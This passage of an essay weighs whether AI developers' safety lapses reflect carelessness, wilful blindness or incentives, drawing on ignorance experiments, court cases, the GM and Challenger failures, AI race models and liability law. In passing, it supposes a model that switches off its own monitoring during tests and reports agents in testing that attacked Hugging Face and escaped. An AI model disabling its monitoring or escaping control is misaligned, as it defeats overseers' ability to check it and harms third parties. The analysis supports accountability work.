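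The reasons people don't look are less clear. Spiekermann, drawing on work with Weiss, suggests that some participants sincerely think fairness demands a sacrifice only when they know it will help. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested how much of the avoidance comes from wanting to look good to oneself or others. In their control condition, participants chose payments for two other people, so they had no selfish choice to excuse. Many still avoided the information. In the first study, about 54% did, compared with 67% when participants' own money was at stake.

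Across four studies, Exley and Kessler attributed at most 19% to 34% of information avoidance to concern about image. They think the rest may come from laziness, inattention, confusion or reluctance to choose between two people's interests. This is good evidence for the razor's defenders, because it suggests most people who don't look aren't trying to protect an excuse. But the share that may come from concern about image is too large to ignore, and observers who see only that someone didn't click a button can't tell why.

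The design of the choice also affects how many people avoid information. In a variant where the participant's own payment was the same under both options, 47% avoided the information when they could go straight to choosing A or B, compared with 25% when they first had to state whether they wanted to see it. A developer could similarly require a named executive to record any decision not to run a promised test. Some tests would no longer be missed through inattention, and a deliberate omission would be harder to pass off as an oversight. This wouldn't stop everyone. Grossman and Hua note that many people in some experiments stay ignorant even when they have to actively choose to.

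A real safety test takes far more effort than a click, so a company may have legitimate reasons not to run one. But companies provide some opportunities for self-deception that the experiments lack. Spiekermann points out that it is much easier to hold on to a biased belief if all one's colleagues share it. The review article *Partial ignorance* suggests that when people can't avoid unwelcome information altogether, they limit their exposure to it, look for information that contradicts it or interpret it to suit themselves. A developer with one alarming test result might commission more tests until it gets a reassuring one, though it might also have good scientific reasons to repeat the test.

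### The Supreme Court's test

The US Supreme Court set out a stricter definition of wilful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). According to the opinion, which WIPO reproduces, the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha copied everything but the cosmetic features of a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. Pentalpha had bought its sample in Hong Kong, where the fryer carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell its version in the United States, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the product.

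When SEB sued, Pentalpha argued that it hadn't known about the patent. A lower court ruled against it for deliberately disregarding a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court held that this standard was too loose. A defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. The Court said these two requirements distinguish wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence.

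Pentalpha lost even under the stricter test. The majority could see no reason for Pentalpha to withhold information from its own lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and shouldn't substitute for it.

Most participants who didn't click the button in the wiggle-room experiment would count as closer to reckless than wilfully blind under this test. They knew of an even chance of harm, which is hardly a high probability, and not clicking is barely an action. The court's second condition goes beyond the Model Penal Code, which requires awareness of a high probability but doesn't mention deliberate steps to avoid confirmation.

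A skipped safety test is therefore weak evidence of wilful blindness on its own. The evidence would be much stronger if a developer's leaders had seen early signs that a model could help with cyberattacks, then hired an outside evaluator and not mentioned those signs. Like Pentalpha, they would have sought an expert opinion while withholding the fact most likely to change it. If they had just forgotten to mention the signs, they would be careless rather than wilfully blind. To tell which it was, an observer would have to find out who briefed the evaluator and what that person knew.

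### Knowledge spread through a company

Sometimes no one at a company knows about a problem, even though no one avoided learning about it. Suppose an engineer knows that a model fails a safety test when it has internet access. A product manager knows that the public version will have internet access, and a lawyer knows that the company has promised not to release any version that fails the test. Together, these facts imply that the company is about to break its promise, but no one knows all three.

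Some American courts have combined what different employees knew and attributed the total to the company, an approach known as the collective knowledge doctrine. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had failed to file the reports that federal law required for such withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if different employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew them all. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and shouldn't escape responsibility just because no single employee knew every part.

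Other courts have resisted combining employees' knowledge in this way, particularly when the law requires a guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, a federal appeals court rejected an instruction that let jurors combine what different employees knew. The court worried that a company could be held to have acted knowingly because of several employees' innocent knowledge. Even in the Bank of New England case, the judge didn't rely on combined knowledge alone. The jury could find that the bank broke the law wilfully only if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

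The sceptics have the better argument about concealment. Concealment requires somebody to know what they are withholding, so a group has not concealed anything if none of its members knew they were withholding it.

But the doctrine's supporters have identified a weakness in the razor. If a company is treated as knowing something only when one person there knows all of it, the company can reduce its apparent fault by keeping its teams apart, and each employee can honestly plead ignorance. A competent developer would make sure that the engineer, the product manager and the lawyer talked before a release, so a company that doesn't is careless even if all three did their jobs well. If its leaders know that warnings keep getting lost and leave the arrangement in place without good reason, they are reckless. If they suspect a particular danger and arrange matters so that the warning won't reach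 them, they are wilfully blind.

### The General Motors ignition switch

The General Motors case shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart, even after a long investigation. The company sold small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that could slip out of position if jostled or pulled by heavy keys. As the ABA Journal's *GM cites 'pattern of incompetence,' fires 15 including legal execs* explains, this could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. GM took more than a decade to recall the cars. GM initially counted at least 13 deaths, but the figure was at least 124 by the time Bloomberg (2015) reported on the company's settlement with prosecutors.

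GM hired Anton Valukas to investigate. He was a former federal prosecutor and the chairman of Jenner & Block, a law firm that already worked for GM. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) found "a pattern of incompetence and neglect" but no deliberate cover-up. According to Insurance Journal (2014), the report covered 11 years of missteps. GM investigators tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park, and lawyers failed to heed warnings that GM could face punitive damages. Top executives, including chief executive Mary Barra, knew few details.

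Much of the report is about scattered knowledge. Some GM engineers knew that the switch could cut the engine, but for years the people handling the problem didn't understand that this would also disable the airbags, so they treated stalling as an inconvenience. One committee that reviewed the fault included engineers responsible for different parts of the vehicle so that they would recognise when a problem in one part affected another. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees". He found it practically impossible to identify who had made the decisions.

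Barra accepted these findings and called the report "brutally tough" (DBusiness, *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*). Fifteen people lost their jobs, and Barra said the report had revealed no conspiracy to hide the facts and no evidence that any employee had traded safety for lower costs.

The consumer group Center for Auto Safety (2014) told Valukas in a letter that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". It accused him of omitting documents which showed that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect, and of failing to consider death and injury reports that had revealed the problem as early as 2004. Neither side was neutral, since the group had long criticized the car industry and Valukas's firm had long advised GM.

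In September 2015, federal prosecutors went further than Valukas and charged GM with wire fraud and with a scheme to conceal the defect from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety regulator. GM agreed to pay $900 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors suspend the charges while the company meets certain conditions. According to the government summary *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, GM admitted that from the spring of 2012 until about February 2014 it failed to disclose a potentially lethal defect to the regulator and the public.

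Anthony Foxx, then the transport secretary, said GM had "actively concealed the truth", in a statement quoted in the ABA Journal's *GM will pay $900M to end US criminal probe over ignition-switch issues*. But the case never went to trial, and Bloomberg reported that prosecutors had charged no individuals. The agreement therefore didn't establish which people at GM had deliberately withheld information from the regulator, or how senior they were.

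The two investigations conflict less than they seem to, because Valukas was explaining more than a decade of delay, while GM's admission covers just under two years at the end of it. Incompetence may explain why GM took so long to understand the defect, but it is a much weaker explanation for why GM then didn't tell the regulator.

Someone who applied the razor in June 2014 could have cited a 325-page report as evidence of carelessness, and might have seen no reason to look further. They would have been right about much of the story but probably wrong about how it ended. Someone who assumed a cover-up from the start would have made the opposite mistake. Prosecutors made progress because they checked the company's account of its own incompetence. Nothing in the record shows that GM offered that account to hide something worse, but outsiders couldn't have ruled that out in advance.

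### Whether scandals are a biased sample

The obvious objection is that General Motors is famous because of what went wrong there. A company that mislays a report, finds it a week later and sends it to the regulator with an apology gets little publicity, so anyone who judges companies by their scandals will greatly overestimate how common concealment is.

This is correct about frequency. Suppose companies file 1,000 safety reports late, 50 of them deliberately. If investigators expose half of the deliberate cases and journalists write about 2% of the careless ones, the public will hear about 25 deliberate delays and 19 careless ones. Most of the delays in the news will be deliberate, although only 5% of all the delays were. The GM case is therefore no guide to the starting odds that an AI developer's late report was deliberate, and disputes over disclosure at AI companies need evidence of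 their own.

But the sample of known cases is also biased in the other direction. In the same example, 25 deliberate delays are never exposed, and outsiders who notice them will probably attribute them to carelessness. Companies that are better at concealment look more innocent, so an absence of scandals is as poor a guide to the true rate as a list of known ones.

The incentive argument also applies if concealment is rare now, because its claim is that concealment will become more common if companies learn that observers will accept an excuse. A presumption of carelessness could therefore start out accurate and become less so because people adopted it. The wiggle-room experiments offer some support for this without relying on scandals, since the researchers recruited ordinary participants and varied what they could avoid knowing. However, those participants were playing for small sums and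 weren't running companies.

Regulators could measure the rate more directly by inspecting the records of randomly selected developers, including ones nobody suspects. They would find honest omissions as well as deliberate ones, and developers would be more likely to get caught.

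## The case that incentives explain more than malice or stupidity

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who writes about measurement and risk, advises observers to consider people's circumstances before attributing their conduct to honest mistakes or deliberate concealment. In *The "Four Horsemen" of Risk Management*, a chapter of his 2009 book *The Failure of Risk Management*, Hubbard quotes Hanlon's razor and adds a "clumsier but more accurate corollary". It says that observers should not blame malice or stupidity for something that "moderately rational individuals following incentives in a complex system of interactions" could have caused. The second edition omits "of interactions".

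Hubbard wrote the chapter after the 2008 financial crisis to introduce a history of how organisations came to manage risk as they do. He argues that people who look after their own interests without coordinating can produce results that look like a plot or mass ignorance. Conspiracy, greed and stupidity, he says, are easy explanations to think of for such results.

Suppose an AI developer's sales director has promised a big customer a new model by June, and the head of research knows that a rival will release a similar one in July. The testing team needs six weeks but gets three, and it reports honestly on the tests it has finished. A lawyer checks that the published summary contains nothing false. The developer releases the model half-tested, although nobody lied, wanted harm or made an elementary mistake. The deadline caused the problem, and an observer who asks only whether someone was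 malicious or stupid will overlook it.

Hanlon's razor requires stupidity to explain the facts adequately, but Hubbard's looser version requires only that incentives can explain them. They nearly always can, because a company usually gains something from whatever it does. Skipping a test saves time, and running it protects the company's reputation. An incentive explanation is informative only if it specifies who gained what and rules something out. For example, it might imply that the company would have run the test without a rival.

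### How a race makes everyone less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

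Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

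Suppose two teams have *e* and *µ* both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and therefore of succeeding. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9 while its rival stays at 1, it will win 59.5% of the time and succeed in 90% of those wins, which raises its chance of success to about 54%. Its rival has the same reason to cut safety. Once both are at 0.9, each team's chance of success is 45%, down from 50%, and each can still gain by cutting further.

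The cutting stops when both teams reach 0.5. Another cut of 0.1 would again raise a team's chance of winning to 59.5%, but the team would then succeed in only 40% of its wins. Its overall chance of success would be 23.8%, slightly less than the 25% it already has. So although each team chose what was best for itself at every step, both end up with half their original chance of success, and half of all races end in disaster.

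Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it *εse*/*µ*. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, because the team has a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway and would then face the extra risk. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). Safety (*s*) therefore falls with more teams or more enmity (*e*), and rises when skill matters more (*µ*). If *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses total safety.

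Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when the teams know more. With *µ* equal to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
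| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning safely, so it takes fewer precautions. When all the capabilities are public, the leader always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how many precautions it can take. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be weak.

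There is some evidence that people behave like the weaker teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a game in which players chose between safe and unsafe development, with the maximum risk set at one of three levels. Players chose unsafe development more readily when they were losing. They had far less at stake than a real company, though, and no colleagues or regulators to answer to.

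The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but safety research can also make a product more reliable and so easier to sell. The argument can still hold, because according to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a race to the bottom only requires that money spent on responsible development speeds a company up less than the same money would elsewhere.

A more serious limitation is that each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do, whereas AI developers release new models every few months and watch each other closely.

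### When rivals hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause development at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by changing course. Restraint is then in each firm's interest, even without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint can both be stable, so a firm may race only because it expects its rival to.

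Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced ahead of safety research, and by 4% if both kept pace with it. If racing ahead carries a constant annual risk, both firms are better off holding back together when that risk is at least 6%. But each firm also gains by getting ahead of the other, so a risk just above 6% may not be enough to make restraint last.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, because the firm can build up a lead before its rival reacts. This is the opposite of the 2013 model's result on secrecy. In that model, firms can't react to each other, so knowing a rival's progress only gives them a reason to cut corners. Real developers can react, so the later result is the better guide to their behavior, although it assumes only two firms and there are more in reality.

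In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) roughly estimates how much competition raises the risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A common limit on research, set to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. If only one company adopted the limit, its rivals would slow down only partly, and most of the benefit would be lost.

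Gan offers these numbers as an illustration, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by another group, the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, then set the strength of competition at the level that would make them do so, so competition was bound to look important. It explains 65% of the difference in risk in the main scenario, averaged over two calculation methods, but only 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. The rest arises because each company bears only part of the danger it creates.

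### What AI developers stand to gain

These models treat the prize for winning as a single number, but at real companies it consists of revenue, investment and the value of the staff's shares. In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission contain unusually detailed figures.

Anthropic's biggest expense is computing. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the first filing, reports that computing and infrastructure cost the company 160% of its revenue in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that the amended filing of 2 November shows $17.0 billion of revenue for the third quarter and about $895.4 billion of future commitments, nearly all for computing. Those commitments equal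 roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, which gives the company a powerful reason to keep growing.

The pressure on Anthropic comes from what it has told investors to expect rather than from a shortage of money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. On Mowshowitz's reading, its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Yet under its safety policy, Anthropic treats rapid AI-driven progress as a danger that calls for extra precautions. In the amended filing, it acknowledged that it might "imminently" reach the threshold for such progress, and about a week later it announced that it had. Any precaution that slowed this progress would also slow the business plan.

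A late release can lose customers quickly. About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges, according to Huxiu, so a customer who prefers a rival's new model can just use Anthropic's less. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models compared poorly with the competition.

If a month's delay for safety testing cost Anthropic 5% of that month's revenue, it would lose about $280 million at the third quarter's rate. California's Senate Bill 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. A scandal or a lawsuit could cost a developer much more than the fine, but those costs are uncertain and would come later than the lost sales.

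Staff often own shares too. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. An engineer with a few million dollars in shares has a personal reason to hope that a test won't delay the next release, but also to fear a disaster that would make the shares worthless.

Much of the harm would fall on people who get none of the profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its shareholders would not pay for any damage beyond that. A disaster that bankrupts the company would cost them the same whether it harmed a thousand people or a million,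 unless they were among the victims.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing barely covers the risks to everyone else. This is weak evidence of indifference, since such filings are meant to inform investors, but it does suggest that candour depends heavily on incentives. Investors can sue a company that hides important risks from them, and Anthropic's filing devotes about 94 pages to risks, while the general public has no comparable document.

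### Whether only profit-maximisers survive

Some critics argue that only companies that act as if profit comes first can stay at the frontier of AI, whatever their founders believed at the start. Training the best models takes more money than donors can provide, so a developer depends on investors and cloud computing companies. If it gives up profit for safety, they can fund a rival instead, and the developer's best researchers may follow.

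OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 supports this argument. The company's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because it had lost confidence in his candour. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) thinks the episode reduced safety overall, because the board members who cared about safety and leading safety researchers have since left. The staff may have acted out of loyalty, concern for their shares or dismay at how the board behaved. Whatever their reasons, the board's legal power to dismiss the chief executive gave it little control when the staff and the computing power could go elsewhere.

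Defenders of the companies reply that the firms have built structures to resist this pressure. In October 2025, OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a social purpose as well as profit. Its non-profit foundation appoints every director, and a foundation committee can veto decisions that affect safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a similar duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and "the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses the majority of Anthropic's board, and the company's seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

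These arrangements protect a company's leaders from shareholders who want more profit, but the leaders may want it too. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, so other people the company harms can't. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a harsher view, that Anthropic's governance is weak and opaque and that fundraising and competition drive its decisions more than its formal safety commitments do.

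Another answer to the critics is that the founders are sincere, and Anthropic also offers an argument for its strategy. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company describing that strategy as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. This may be correct. But a founder who accepts it has to stay at the frontier to do any good, and so needs the same investors, computing power and release dates as a founder who only wants to get rich.

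Still, the claim that only profit-maximisers survive is too strong. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the US government all lawful uses of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to the filing, the dispute could seriously harm Anthropic's reputation and drive customers away. A company that cared only about profit would probably have given in, and Anthropic is still at the frontier. It also recorded $2.0 billion of charges in the third quarter for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit.

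Both examples are limited because principles attract staff and some customers, and neither decision required Anthropic to slow its research while rivals carried on. The examples show that a successful developer has some room to put other things ahead of profit. That room is probably smallest where safety requires delay, because a company can recover from a lost contract more easily than from falling a year behind.

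### How it happens without a villain

Incentives can change what a company does, even if nobody there consciously puts profit ahead of safety, by changing who works there. Suppose 40 of a developer's 100 researchers want it to move more slowly. Every year a quarter of them resign in frustration, compared with 5% of the others. After three years, 17 of the cautious researchers and 51 of the others remain, so the cautious share has fallen from 40% to 25%. That share will fall further if the company replaces the leavers with people keen to join a fast-moving business. The researchers as a group will become more relaxed about risk without any of them having changed their mind.

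People also engage in motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusion they would like to reach while believing they are being fair. The experiments on wilful ignorance and "motivated errors" are evidence that people do this for small sums of money, and a career at an AI company is worth much more. The belief that one's own company is the safest is an obvious candidate for motivated reasoning. If the leaders of three rival companies each believe it, at least two are wrong, and all three have concluded that they should keep going. One way to check whether such a belief is motivated is to ask what evidence would make the company stop, and whether it wrote that down before the evidence arrived.

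The third mechanism is normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed these joints, and the designers had intended that hot gas would never damage the rings. But in November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and a second ring sat behind it as a backup. NASA accepted the risk and continued flying.

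More damage followed, and each time the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted. A little erosion had surprised them in 1981, but within a few years they expected it. The worst leak so far came in January 1985, after unusually cold weather, when gas got past a first ring. When a first ring burned through on a flight that April, NASA placed a formal restriction on further launches, then waived it before every flight.

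On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the advice. The data on cold were patchy, and the boosters' O-rings had also suffered damage on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer, then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

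Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, including the formal procedure for waivers, although she had expected to find that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. Pressure to launch had affected what everyone regarded as normal, so nobody had to decide that the schedule was worth seven lives. This is close to what Hubbard describes, and calling it "malice" or "stupidity" would be misleading.

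Vaughan's account may be too generous to the managers. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo that a failure of the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. The evening before the launch, the managers heard a direct recommendation not to proceed. The presidential commission on the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final decision never learned of the engineers' objections. People who had stopped seeing the warning signs were careless at most, but some of those who heard the warning that night and pressed on may have been reckless.

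An AI developer could drift in the same way. Suppose its rule is to stop work if a model switches off its own monitoring during a test. The first time this happens, the staff stop, find a plausible explanation and see that it did no damage. By the fifth time, they fill in a standard form and carry on. They may be right to, because some anomalies are harmless, but that depends on whether they know why the earlier incidents did no harm.

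### Whether incentives are an excuse

Explaining a decision by its incentives does not determine how blameworthy it was. An executive who recklessly releases a model to beat a rival is following an incentive, and most fraud has a financial motive. Ballantyne and Ditto's broad definition counts unwarranted self-interest as malice, so it makes some of the conduct that Hubbard would attribute to incentives malicious. Hubbard's rule is good advice about where to look for causes, but using it to rule out fault would be the same mistake as stopping at "carelessness".

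Under the Model Penal Code, duress is a defence to a crime only if someone used or threatened unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted, so the fear of losing customers doesn't qualify. The defence is also unavailable to people who recklessly put themselves in a situation where such threats were likely. That second condition is useful for judging a company's claim that competition left it no choice, even where no crime is involved. A developer's leaders chose to compete, and they decided how much computing to buy and what to promise investors. If an $895 billion commitment later makes a delay unaffordable, the people who signed the contracts can't claim that the pressure was imposed on them.

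Incentives are a better excuse for people with less power. A junior tester who gets three weeks for six weeks' work can do little except say so or resign. A manager can ask for more time, and a chief executive can postpone the launch. So an explanation based on incentives often shifts the blame from whoever left the test unfinished to whoever set the deadline or decided what to reward.

The best defence of company leaders is that no company can change the race alone. Gan's model partly supports this, since in it one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Anthropic appears to accept this reasoning. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

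But companies can influence the rules as well as follow them. A developer that says competition prevents it from being more careful should welcome a rule that binds its competitors too. If it opposes every such rule, the excuse is much less believable. The record is mixed. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed later that month provides for safety audits, but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Anthropic endorsed California's Senate Bill 53, as Lansing reports. It had opposed a stronger bill in 2024, but softened its opposition after the legislature amended that bill. A company can have good reasons to oppose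 a particular bill, so outsiders should look at which common rules it has supported and whether those rules would require it to give anything up.

People who know how incentives distort judgement also have a responsibility to guard against it. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The official investigation compared this with the history of the booster joints. By then Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years, so NASA's leaders had much less excuse for missing the pattern than in 1986. The leaders of AI companies have even less excuse, because they write about racing and commercial pressure in their own filings and essays.

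## The case for judging conduct without settling motive

Outsiders often have to respond to a developer's conduct before they can tell whether carelessness, concealment or commercial pressure explains it. On a fourth view, they should decide in advance what a developer must show, such as the results of the tests it promised, and treat a failure to show it the same way whatever the reason.

The main argument for this view is that evidence of motive arrives late. By the time a court decides what a company knew, the company may have replaced the model several times. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California's attorney general announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The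 state sued in November, but the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* made its allegations "on information and belief", which is how lawyers mark facts that a plaintiff believes but doesn't know at first hand. The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, but also alleges that it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is worse than missing one, and after three months of formal investigation the state had not committed itself to either.

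### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If critics have to show that a model is dangerous, a missing test helps the developer, because the critics have no result to cite. If the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, the missing test counts against it. The developer is also much better able to provide the missing evidence, since it has the model, the logs and the staff.

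American drug law shifted this burden after a disaster in 1937. The S. E. Massengill Company had sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide, dissolved in a poison, diethylene glycol. It had checked the flavour and appearance but not the toxicity, and more than 100 people died. No law required safety tests, so the Food and Drug Administration had to seize the stock on the technicality that the name "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none. A better understanding of the company's motives would not have fixed this gap in the law, even though Hanlon's razor seems to fit the case, since a drug company has no reason to poison its customers. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug.

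Britain did something similar for oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator of an offshore installation must now submit a safety case, a structured argument that the installation is safe enough for its intended use, and can't start work until the regulator accepts it. The operator makes an overall claim, breaks it into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

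A safety case for an AI model might rest partly on the claim that outsiders can't get working hacking tools out of it. The developer would support this claim with test results and reasons to think the test would have detected the ability. If the test is missing, the claim has no support and the release has to wait, whether an engineer misread the schedule or an executive was afraid of the result.

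Requiring AI developers to prove safety is difficult because safety testing is immature. Drug companies can run trials of a kind that regulators broadly accept, but AI developers have no equivalent, so they might never be able to release anything. Some critics would welcome that, but they should argue openly for a ban instead of introducing one through the rules of evidence.

A narrower burden avoids this problem. The developer would have to show that it ran the tests it promised and reported all the results, and identify who approved the release. It could do this however immature the science is. But this burden protects the public less, because a developer could meet it with a test that reveals very little.

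### How strict liability works

A developer that has the burden of proof can still avoid liability by showing that it was careful, but under strict liability it has to pay for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

The classic case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (House of Lords, 1868). John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but didn't seal them properly, and water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands hadn't known about the shafts, but he had to pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. American courts apply similar rules to defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. If a court treated AI models the same way, a developer would be liable even if a dishonest contractor had sent it convincing but fabricated test results.

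Strict liability can also improve a company's incentives when outsiders can't see inside it. Suppose a $2 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. If the developer must pay for any accident, whether or not it was careless, it expects to lose $5 million without the precaution and $3 million with it, including the cost of the precaution, so it takes the precaution. Now suppose the developer pays only if the victims can prove carelessness, which they manage 30% of the time when it has skipped the precaution. Skipping it then costs $1.5 million on average, which is less than the price of the precaution, so the developer saves money by being careless.

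Under strict liability, victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm. If criminals used the model, the developer can argue that the criminals are responsible, and New York's new AI law explicitly preserves that argument. Strict liability also applies only after somebody gets hurt, and a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe. Strict liability is therefore a poor substitute for checks before release.

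In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the safety of ChatGPT, with claims that include strict liability, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation (PPC Land, 2026). The state could win on strict liability by proving that a defective product caused harm. Negligence also requires proof of a lack of reasonable care, and fraud generally requires proof that OpenAI knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the product liability claims as the most consequential of the ten counts. Altman's state of mind matters least for those claims, although the state also accuses him of "reckless and willful conduct".

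### How sure an observer needs to be

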